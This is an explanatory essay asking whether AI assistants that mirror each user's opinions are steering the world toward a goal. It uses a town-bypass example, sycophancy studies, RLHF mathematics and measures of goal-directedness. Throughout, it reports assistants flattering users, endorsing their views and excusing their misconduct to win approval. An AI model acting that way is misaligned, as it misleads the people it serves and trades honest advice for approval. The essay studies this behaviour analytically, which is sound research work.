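# Does an AI That Mirrors Each User's Views Steer the World Toward a Consistent State?

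## What does it mean for a mirroring assistant to steer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with their users, even when those users disagree with one another. Suppose Ana and Ben live in a town where the council plans to build a bypass. Ana favours the road because lorries shake her windows all night. Ben opposes it because it would cut through the meadows where he walks. Both mention their view when they ask the same assistant about the plan. The assistant tells Ana about quieter streets and safer crossings, and concludes that she is right. It also tells Ben he is right, after describing lost habitat and how new roads fill up with new traffic.

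The replies push Ana toward the bypass and Ben away from it. It is hard to say whether this counts as steering, because steering implies a goal and neither building the bypass nor leaving it unbuilt could be the goal of both replies. But the replies are related, since anyone who knew Ana's and Ben's views beforehand could have predicted both.

### Sycophancy and mirroring

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described it as matching a user's beliefs rather than giving truthful answers. Agreement is often correct. If Ana says that the council published a traffic survey in March, and it did, the assistant is right to confirm it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026),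 in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Mirroring is the form of sycophancy in which the answer follows the user's view, so that opposed users get opposed answers. On a contested question, one conversation is not enough to detect it. Ana's reply alone might be a decent summary of the case for the road, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with Ben's. Researchers therefore often compare matched prompts. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes how they hold the task fixed, vary the user's stance and check whether the model's judgment changes. Sharma and colleagues did this with comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The 2023 assistants they tested gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they liked it, and more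 negative feedback when users said they disliked it.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a real trial of Ana and Ben. It tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, gun rights and vaccine safety. A second language model played the user, once as a supporter of the claim, once as an opponent and once as someone undecided. After five turns, a third model judged the assistant's final position. An assistant has a position of its own if it reaches the same one with all three users, and it is mirroring if its position changes sides with the user. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the simulated user asked for an opinion directly, and 79% when the user only argued. These users had instructions to press harder at every turn, so the figures describe determined arguers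 better than people who mention a preference in passing.

Ana may not even need to mention her views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 students, then had two models explain political topics with and without that history. The explanations moved toward a student's outlook only when the model could infer that outlook from the history. By the students' own ratings, one model inferred it at least roughly correctly for 45% of them and the other for 71%. Mirroring depends on information about the user's views, and an assistant that remembers past chats has more of it.

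### Deferring to a view and deferring to a person

The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviour that has little to do with opinions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the assistant defers to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or quietly, through framing, omission or tone. The table gives examples of each kind from the bypass, with the number of papers that dealt with it. Some papers dealt with several kinds.

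| What the assistant defers to | Open form | Quiet form |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Agrees with Ben that the plan has no flood study, when it has one (44 papers) | Carries on without correcting him (11) |
| An opinion | Endorses the bypass because Ana does (30) | Gives Ana mostly the arguments in favour (16) |
| Abilities or character | Praises Ana's letter to the council beyond its merits (12) | Lowers its standards when commenting on the letter (1) |
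| Feelings | Assures Ben that his fury is justified, whatever the council did (11) | Leaves out criticism that might upset him (5) |

The question of steering mainly concerns positions, especially opinions. The assistant pushes Ana and Ben apart when it defers to their views, but not when it flatters them, since it tells both that they are thoughtful and well informed. Flattery still matters indirectly because it may make people enjoy the assistant and return to it.

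Mirroring can be quiet as well as open. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and quiet deference to a position averaged 1.20, about the same as open deference at 1.13. An assistant could push Ana and Ben apart without saying anything false, by choosing which true statements to include. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and make no assumption about intent. That convention suits this question, because a definition that included approval-seeking would assume the answer.

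### One training signal, opposite answers

A single procedure, training on human ratings, can produce both replies. A language model first learns to predict text, and then learns from curated examples to respond to requests. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which estimates how much a person would like a given answer to a given request, and they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The score depends on the request as well as the answer, so if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, "the bypass is a good idea" scores well after Ana's message and badly after Ben's. The assistant learns to agree with whoever is asking, which leads it to give opposite answers to people with opposite views, even if no one wrote a rule about roads or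 cares about them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this into mathematics. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure.) Write $x$ for the request and $y$ for the answer. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer before this stage of training, $r(x,y)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the optimization, then the ideal end point is

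$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to back or oppose the bypass, whoever asks. Let the reward be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and set $\beta = 2$. The agreeing answer becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. The assistant now backs the bypass about 88% of the time when Ana asks and about 12% of the time when Ben asks, although the reward function and $\beta$ are the same for both.

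Shapira and colleagues prove that the size of the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of an agreeing answer before optimization. A model therefore hardly shifts on questions where it was already nearly certain what to answer, regardless of the user's stance. It can shift much more on a question such as a local planning dispute, where it is less certain.

Ratings are unlikely to be the whole cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before the preference stage began.

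### Where a direction could show up

The discussion so far covers only the assistant's replies. A direction could also show up in what Ana and Ben later believe or do, or in the town as a whole, but evidence about one of these levels doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

A slanted reply might not change Ana's views if she discounts it as too eager to please, but it might if she takes it at face value. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats the way replies affect beliefs as a sampling problem. An assistant that picks evidence to fit what Ana already thinks gives her a biased sample, which misleads her if she treats it as a fair one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) likewise separates the slant of the replies from its effect on choices, which someone may be unable to predict even if they are confident about the slant. In its survey of 249 experts, 84.7% correctly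 predicted that a chatbot would be sycophantic. The next question was how conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would affect polarization, the gap between the average final choices of people who began with opposite leanings.

For the population it helps to have numbers. A belief can be written as a probability between 0 and 1. Let $p_i$ be the probability that resident $i$ gives to the statement "the bypass would do the town more good than harm". For $n$ residents, the average belief $m$ and the spread $V$, measured by the variance, are

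$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - m)^2.$$

Suppose the town has only two people, Ana at 0.7 and Ben at 0.3, so the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.04. If each conversation with a mirroring assistant moves the user 0.1 further in the direction they already lean, Ana ends at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the spread has risen to 0.09. An assistant with a fixed opinion in favour of the road would instead move both of them up by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.4, which raises the average to 0.6 and leaves the spread at 0.04. The net drift is the change in the average, so mirroring produces none in this example.

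Actions may not change in the same way as beliefs. If Ana and Ben both vote in a referendum on the road, the mirrored conversations don't change either vote, because neither person's belief has crossed 0.5. They may still campaign harder or stop listening to each other.

### Shared target or no direction

One answer to the puzzle is that the pushes share a target, meaning a state or quantity that the assistant's behaviour tends to bring about from many starting points and to restore when disturbed. A thermostat has a single set point, even though it heats a cold room and cools a hot one. On this view, the assistant's target concerns the user rather than the bypass. Each reply makes its reader more likely to react favourably, or reduces disagreement in the conversation. "Ana is pleased and Ben is pleased" describes a state of the world, even though it doesn't mention the bypass. If the assistant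 reliably produces that state across millions of people with all sorts of opinions, then its influence is directed, and we would expect its pushes to vary as it adapts to each user.

The other answer is that the assistant's pushes have no overall direction. Across all users, it favours no outcome on the bypass. It would have pushed Ana the other way if she had held Ben's opinion, and it doesn't try to correct the total if more people like Ben turn up. A defender of this view can add that a description such as "brings about agreement" applies too easily to show that the assistant has an aim. A bathroom mirror reliably produces a likeness of whoever stands before it, and nobody thinks it has an aim. The assistant may not be seeking approval either. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt.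 In their tests, a user's false belief shifted the answers about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would.

People disagree partly because they are looking at different levels. Those who see a shared target are usually thinking of the reply and the user's reaction, while those who see no direction are thinking of the population's average opinion. A pattern can be entirely regular across individual conversations and still cancel out in the average. But there is also a real dispute about whether a system can steer the world toward a target that has to be described relative to each user ("whatever this person already thinks").

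### Why it matters for systems without goals

The question matters most to people who hope to build powerful AI that answers questions without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain how the world behaves and assign probabilities to its explanations, rather than act to imitate or please people. The proposal is motivated by the worry that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather power, since both help with nearly everything. An assistant that only answers questions about bypasses is less like this design than it looks if its answers steer toward the same outcome, because the ratings have then given it a goal of sorts that nobody intended.

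Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take roughly that view. They list sycophancy as a present-day example of misalignment, and they argue that training on evaluators' preferences rewards outputs for their effects on people and so selects for outputs that steer. They propose keeping the consequences of deployed answers out of the training signal entirely. They also describe a behavioural sign of aim: reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Their safety argument relies on this sign, and it covers harms that require many coordinated errors across queries or users, but not uncoordinated honest mistakes.

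Mirroring doesn't fit neatly into either class. The slants in Ana's and Ben's replies are coordinated with each reader's opinion, but not with respect to the road. If coordination with readers' opinions matters, mirroring is an early and mild case of what Bengio and colleagues want to rule out, and the natural response is to stop using approval in training. If it doesn't, mirroring is closer to an accuracy problem, and developers could keep using ratings while they fix the data.

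Answering questions may also be impossible without agency in the relevant sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a question-answering machine that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, and it has less control and a narrower channel than a robot would. By that standard, the assistant acts on Ana and Ben however its developers trained it, but it is unclear whether those actions share an aim.

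## What would count as one target behind opposite pushes?

You can find a thermostat's target by opening a window in winter and seeing what temperature the room returns to. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of an optimizing system on this kind of recovery. Such a system moves toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to complete systems, such as a room with its heater. No part of the system needs intentions, and nobody has to decide which part does the steering. We can therefore start testing the system made up of Ana, Ben and their assistant without any view about what the assistant wants.

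Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, $x = 1$, and repeatedly moves the guess downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which has its minimum, zero, where $x^2 = 2$. Each step subtracts one thousandth of the slope, $4x(x^2-2)$, from the guess. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the guess with 3, the next step starts to move it back toward the root, and the program still ends at 1.41421. Most software doesn't recover like this. Overwriting a variable inside a busy web server will probably crash it or make it return nonsense.

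Billiard balls fail the test because moving one a few inches while they are all rolling changes the arrangement they come to rest in. A satellite also fails, since a small push puts it into a new orbit and nothing draws it back to the old one.

### Changing Ana's mind halfway

As in the earlier example, each conversation with the mirroring assistant shifts Ana's belief in the bypass by 0.1, so two conversations take it from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose a neighbour then disturbs the system by showing her a forecast in which the lorries stay on her street, and her belief drops to 0.4. When she mentions her doubts to the assistant, it agrees with them, and her belief falls to 0.3, then to 0.2 after another conversation.

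Ana and the assistant agreed again within one reply, but her old belief did not return, and the assistant is now pushing her further from it. An assistant with a fixed opinion in favour of the road would instead push her from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, and would keep disagreeing with her until she agreed. Before the neighbour's visit, nobody could have told the two assistants apart by watching Ana.

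Under Flint's test, Ana and the mirroring assistant form an optimizing system whose target is agreement, and Ben and the assistant form another with the same target. The return to agreement is only a tendency, since the typical assistant in the trial by Nogueira and colleagues did not always follow its users, even under steady pressure.

Flint also requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle isn't an optimizing system, because the water stays where it was and a spilled drop never returns. Agreement meets the requirement better, but how much better depends on the scale used for views. If Ana's view and the assistant's answer can each only be yes or no, two of the four combinations are agreements, so the target is a weak one. If both can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a gap of up to 0.05 counts as agreement, only about 10% of the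 combinations qualify.

### Could certainty be the target?

There may be a target in Ana's beliefs after all, because Flint's definition allows several end states. A ball in a valley with two hollows can settle in either. A tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, but in a different shape.

The square-root program also has a second end state. Flint treats the positive root as its only target, but $(x^2-2)^2$ also reaches zero at $x = -\sqrt{2}$. If someone overwrites the guess with −3, the program settles at −1.41421. Which root it finds depends on which side of zero the guess is on, much as the direction of Ana's next push depends on which side of 0.5 she is on. Perhaps "certain for" and "certain against" together form the target set, and the neighbour only moved her from one side of 0.5 to the other.

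The set of states in which everyone is certain becomes a very small share of the possibilities as the number of people grows. If a belief counts as certain when it lies within 0.05 of either end of the scale, then a tenth of the scale qualifies for one person, a hundredth of the possible pairs for two people, and one combination in ten billion for ten people. Flint argues that the universe is not an optimizing system aimed at disorder, because nearly all of its possible configurations are disordered already. A town where everyone is certain, by contrast, is an extremely unusual arrangement of beliefs. If a mirroring assistant reliably produced it from ordinary starting points, the town and the assistant together would meet the definition of an optimizing system.

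But the set is small only in that it excludes indecision. In a town of 10,000 people it still contains $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations, and the number of residents in favour of the bypass can be anything from none to all of them, so a councillor couldn't use it to predict whether the road will have support. A mirroring assistant could therefore have a target for how sure people are but no target for which side they take. I would put more weight on agreement than on certainty, however, because the certainty version assumes that each push continues until the person reaches the end of the scale, and real people may stop well short of it.

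Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it as robust as before. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to another room, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to the top of a hill. One sentence from Ana reverses the assistant's push on her beliefs. An observer can therefore describe the assistant as having either a single fixed target, agreement, or a changeable target concerning the road, which each user sets by typing. Both descriptions fit everything in the example, and Flint's definition gives no reason to prefer one.

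### Goals that help to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, offered a different standard. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If the predictions succeed reliably, the thing has those beliefs and goals, and nothing further needs to be true of it. The method works well on a chess computer, since someone who knows nothing about its circuits can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose a rook. Observers may choose whether to use this method, but Dennett insists that whether it works is an objective fact.

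To show what an observer misses without it, he imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order for shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. The replies to Ana and Ben share few words, so someone predicting them word by word would treat them as unrelated. The prediction "It will side with whoever is asking" covers both, along with thousands of replies that nobody has read yet.

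*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal. The calculation begins with a decision $D$, the information $S$ the system has when making it, and a utility function $U$ that scores the outcomes.

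The next step is to work out what pursuing $U$ would look like at every level of skill. A clumsy agent can have a goal too, so it would be wrong to compare the system only with a perfect one. For each average score that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because any less random policy would build in assumptions beyond the goal and the skill. When there is only one decision, these policies have the form

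$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it picks the best option more often, and when $\beta$ is negative it favours the worst.

Finally, find the $\beta$ that best predicts what the system does, and compare it with blind guessing. The measure of success is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the actual choice. With $k$ options, a blind guess gives each a probability of $1/k$, so

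$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. Let $U$ be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for choosing a side at random. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

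The score is small because one move is weak evidence. But over 20 moves like these, the cheese-seeking prediction would typically be about 47 times as probable as the coin toss.

### Scoring the assistant

Now put the user in place of the cheese. Half of the users think that the answer to some question is yes, half think it is no, and the assistant's answer matches the user's view 80% of the time. For the goal "the answer matches the user", the arithmetic is the same as for the mouse:

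$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

For the goal "the answer is yes", the user's view doesn't affect the score, so every available prediction has the form "yes with probability $q$, whoever asks". The assistant says yes to 80% of one half of the users and 20% of the other half, which makes $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ overall. The best $q$ is therefore 0.5, the same as a coin toss, so the MEG is zero.

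If 70% of the users favour yes, the assistant says yes in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of cases, and the goal "the answer is yes" gains a little:

$$0.62 \ln 0.62 + 0.38 \ln 0.38 - \ln 0.5 = -0.664 + 0.693 \approx 0.03.$$

The assistant's policy hasn't changed. The table extends the calculation to other groups of users.

| Users who favour yes | Answers that are yes | MEG for "the answer matches the user" | MEG for "the answer is yes" |
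|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The top row puts numbers on the original puzzle: the answers show a clear direction only when they are considered together with the users' views. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that take instructions, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only if the instruction is among the variables that define the target. In the bottom row, the two goals tie. If everyone in town favoured the bypass, no amount of data from the town would show whether the assistant was mirroring its users or campaigning for the road. If even one person opposed it, the assistant's answers to that person would start to show which it was doing.

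MEG is unsigned, so a contrarian assistant that contradicts its users 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for "the answer matches the user". Its behaviour is just as predictable from that goal, with $\beta = -\ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score shows that the answers depend on users' views, but not that the assistant flatters users.

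MEG is also zero for anything the system cannot affect. The assistant's answers correlate strongly with what Ana thought before she opened the chat, but "Ana already favoured the bypass" scores zero as a goal because no answer can change it. "The bypass gets built" also scores zero if the council has signed the contracts. The zero in the top row of the table has a different cause. There, the assistant controls its answers completely but shows no overall preference for yes.

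*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that also starts from Dennett but doesn't name a goal in advance. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from solving a randomly chosen task with how likely it is to arise in some less goal-directed way. In the preferred version, the tasks reward only a few states, which favours policies that plan several steps ahead. There is little such planning to measure in an assistant that answers one question at a time, so MEG is the better tool for this puzzle.

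### The charge that any behaviour has a target

One objection is that any behaviour has a common target if the target is described loosely enough. Imagine an assistant that tosses a coin once for each of its first hundred users and always gives that user the answer that came up. Afterwards, someone writes down the results as a goal: Ana hears yes, Ben hears yes, Carla hears no, and so on. The assistant meets this goal perfectly and scores 0.69, far more than the mirroring assistant scores for agreement. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. Their remedy is to define goals over variables that exclude the actions. This is hard to apply to "the answer matches the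 user", because that goal is partly about the answer itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) press the objection further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each goal has more specific and more general alternatives, and the observed behaviour often fits several. Likewise, the assistant's replies to Ana might be aimed at agreement, a thumbs-up, a quiet conversation or her return tomorrow.

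Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that MEG can confuse lacking a goal with lacking an opportunity. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every move serves the goal equally well, so pursuing it looks the same as wandering at random. Similarly, if Ben gives five stars to everything, an assistant that seeks high ratings has no reason to tell him one thing rather than another, and his conversations contain no evidence of what it seeks. They conclude that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

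Dennett discussed a version of this worry decades earlier. He observed that the lectern in his lecture hall could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The description is accurate but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would stand still and chose the desire to fit. The same complaint applies to the list of coin tosses, which suggests that anyone who proposes a target should state it first and then show that it predicts behaviour in cases that weren't used to choose it. The list can't predict the answer user 101 will get, whereas "the answer matches the user" gives a prediction that is right 80% of the time.

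New cases can also distinguish between goals that fit the old cases equally well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on text maps. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the maps, or swapped the start with the goal. That is good evidence that the model was trying to reach the goal square rather than, say, head for the top right. They then added a key with no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward it, an attraction that could not have shown up on maps without keys.

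For the assistant, the informative users are those for whom the candidate targets predict different replies. If someone gives high ratings only to people who argue back, an assistant that aims at approval will argue, while one that aims at agreement will agree. How real models behave in such cases is evidence about particular targets and needs a separate discussion. Rajcic and Søgaard are still right that two goals are equally good if they predict the same behaviour in every case anyone can construct, and that choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Dennett also allows that two rival interpretations of a person may work about equally well. It doesn't follow that all goals are equally good, and the list of coin tosses is plainly a bad one.

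Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of Flint's essay that its definition is too broad. Mathematicians call a set of states that a system tends toward an attractor, and bacteria and a warming climate have attractors too. She says Flint leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in.

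This limits what the experiment on Ana can show. A ball in a valley also passes Flint's test, so passing it isn't enough to show that the assistant is an agent. The assistant goes some way toward Kosoy's stricter standard, because it starts without information about who will write to it, and Jain and colleagues found that models can infer a user's outlook from past chats. But an assistant that keeps agreeing with a user who visibly hates being agreed with has learned only what she thinks, not how she responds to agreement.

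### A rule for answering or an aim in the world

Requiring a proposed target to predict new cases rules out targets that someone made up after the fact. But passing this test doesn't show that the assistant has an aim, because a simple rule can predict just as well. The rule "give the answer that the user already favours" predicts the reply to user 101 as well as the target "bring about agreement with the user" does. A mirror follows a similar rule and reflects new faces correctly, though it has no aim.

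Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell a story by Elizabeth Anscombe about a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what should change when a list doesn't match the basket. If the basket has margarine and the shopper's list has butter, he has bought the wrong thing and should change what is in the basket. If the detective's list has butter, he should correct the list. Many philosophers think that beliefs are like the detective's list, which is meant to fit the world, and that desires are like the shopper's, which he changes the world to fit.

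When Ana changed her mind about the bypass, the mirroring assistant restored agreement by changing its answer, as the detective would. The assistant with a fixed opinion behaved like the shopper, since it kept its answer and tried to change Ana's mind. If mirroring only means fitting words to users, then "agreement" describes how the assistant chooses its answers, and calling it a state toward which the assistant steers the world would be misleading. The effects on Ana's beliefs would be real, but they would be side effects.

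Sobel and Copp doubt that the distinction can define belief and desire, and one of their counterexamples fits the assistant well. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but only while they are winning. Her desire gives way to the facts, as a belief is supposed to, yet while it lasts she really does want them to win. Even if her deeper desire is to support whichever team wins, Sobel and Copp answer, she can satisfy it only by actually siding with a particular team. An assistant that aims to agree with whoever is present would be in Sue's position. During a conversation it would really be pushing for the road, but it would stop as soon as the user no longer supported the road. So the fact that an assistant drops positions easily doesn't show that it has no higher-level aim.

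A better test is to block the easy route. Flint compares a ball that rolls down a valley by itself with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If a barrier is put across the slope, the first ball stops, but the robot lifts the second one over. Similarly, if the developer forbade the assistant to endorse planning schemes, an assistant that merely follows the matching rule would only decline to take Ana's side. If it aimed at agreement, we would expect it to find another way, perhaps by talking her into a milder view that it is allowed to share, or by moving the conversation to something they can both condemn. Reaching the same result by a variety of means would count in favour of an aim.

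The evidence on the mechanism so far fits the simpler reading. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models and traced their agreement with users on factual questions largely to a limited set of early components that carry the user's stated opinion forward and bias the answer.

It also matters where we look for the aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will charge a different price. A rock that happens to block a pipe won't adjust if the pipe gets wider. A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before and make things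 worse. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The paper draws the same conclusion about systems trained on rewards. A policy that is frozen after training generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

Suppose residents of Ana's town start giving their highest ratings to replies that challenge them. An assistant that follows a fixed rule of agreeing would keep agreeing with everyone. If the developers retrained it on the new ratings, it would learn to disagree, at least to the extent that its mirroring came from ratings. (Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models did not come from ratings.) The retrained assistant would push Ana away from the bypass and Ben toward it. It would no longer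 agree with them, but their approval would return to its earlier level, so approval is a better candidate than agreement for the target of the assistant and its training taken together.

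## Which common target best explains mirroring?

The replies to Ana and Ben might serve any of four targets: agreement between the assistant and its user, the user's approval, continued use of the product, or less disagreement among people. The first three are indistinguishable in ordinary conversations. Telling Ana that she is right about the bypass brings the assistant into agreement with her, probably pleases her, and gives her a reason to come back. The fourth also seems to fit at first, since neither chat contains an argument. The table lists less ordinary situations and what an assistant with each target would do in them.

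| Target | Ana says she enjoys being argued with | Ben says he was wrong to shout at a councillor | Ana has the answer she came for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Agrees with her about the road anyway | Agrees that he was wrong | Stops |
| The user's approval | Argues with her | Reassures him, if he hopes for that | Stops on a pleasant note |
| Continued use | Argues with her, if that will bring her back | Reassures him and invites him to say more | Raises something new to discuss |
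| Less disagreement among people | Looks for common ground between her and Ben | Suggests that he apologize | Suggests that she talk to Ben |

### Agreeing with people and comforting them

Real models often reassure people in Ben's position. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". A model may reply that the user did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense. That reply fails if the assistant is aiming at agreement, because it contradicts the user, but it may well succeed if the aim is approval, because it comforts them.

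Cheng and colleagues measured how common such comfort is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models told the poster they were not at fault. Some posters may have privately believed they were innocent, so agreement could still be the target if the models were agreeing with that hidden belief. But an assistant that looks past people's words to what they would like to hear is in effect tracking approval.

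Jain and colleagues measured comforting and mirroring separately in their study of students' chat histories. The students had sent an average of 90 everyday questions each to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten situations from the same Reddit forum, which they rewrote so that any student could have asked about them. The forum had again judged the original posters to be in the wrong, and each request ended with some form of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person asking was at fault. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

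Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short profile of the student like the ones commercial assistants keep in memory. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
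| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Despite Gemini's 45-point rise, other results from the study make it less likely that the model used what it knew about the students to please them. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may have more influence than the facts about the user. For the two models where they could check, the accuracy of a model's guesses about a student's personality made no significant difference to how readily it excused that student. They also tried filling the context with unrelated conversations, generated by ChatGPT, about facts and writing tasks. These contained nothing about the student, so they couldn't have helped an assistant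 win that student's approval, but they still raised the rate by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

Mirroring a political view depended modestly on information about the user. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each political explanation came to their own views. When a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. About half the time, students rated the versions with and without their history differently, so some of the variation probably had nothing to do with their politics.

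Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a sharper split between comforting users and agreeing with them. They added invented user descriptions, with details such as age, education and personality, to requests for nine models. The descriptions generally made the models more emotionally validating. They also made the models less likely to accept the user's framing when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

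If an adviser aimed only for agreement, it would be odd for the same information to make the adviser both warmer and more willing to challenge the user. A good adviser who wanted approval might respond in both ways.

Kelley and Riedl found no significant change in how the models assigned blame in Reddit disputes, which seems to conflict with the large effect of memory profiles. But they did not tell the models how to use the descriptions, which may explain the difference.

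### What training rewarded

Approval has an advantage over the other candidates because developers are known to have trained assistants on it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers, and people's choices between them, from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these comparisons. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs that had not been used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful answers.

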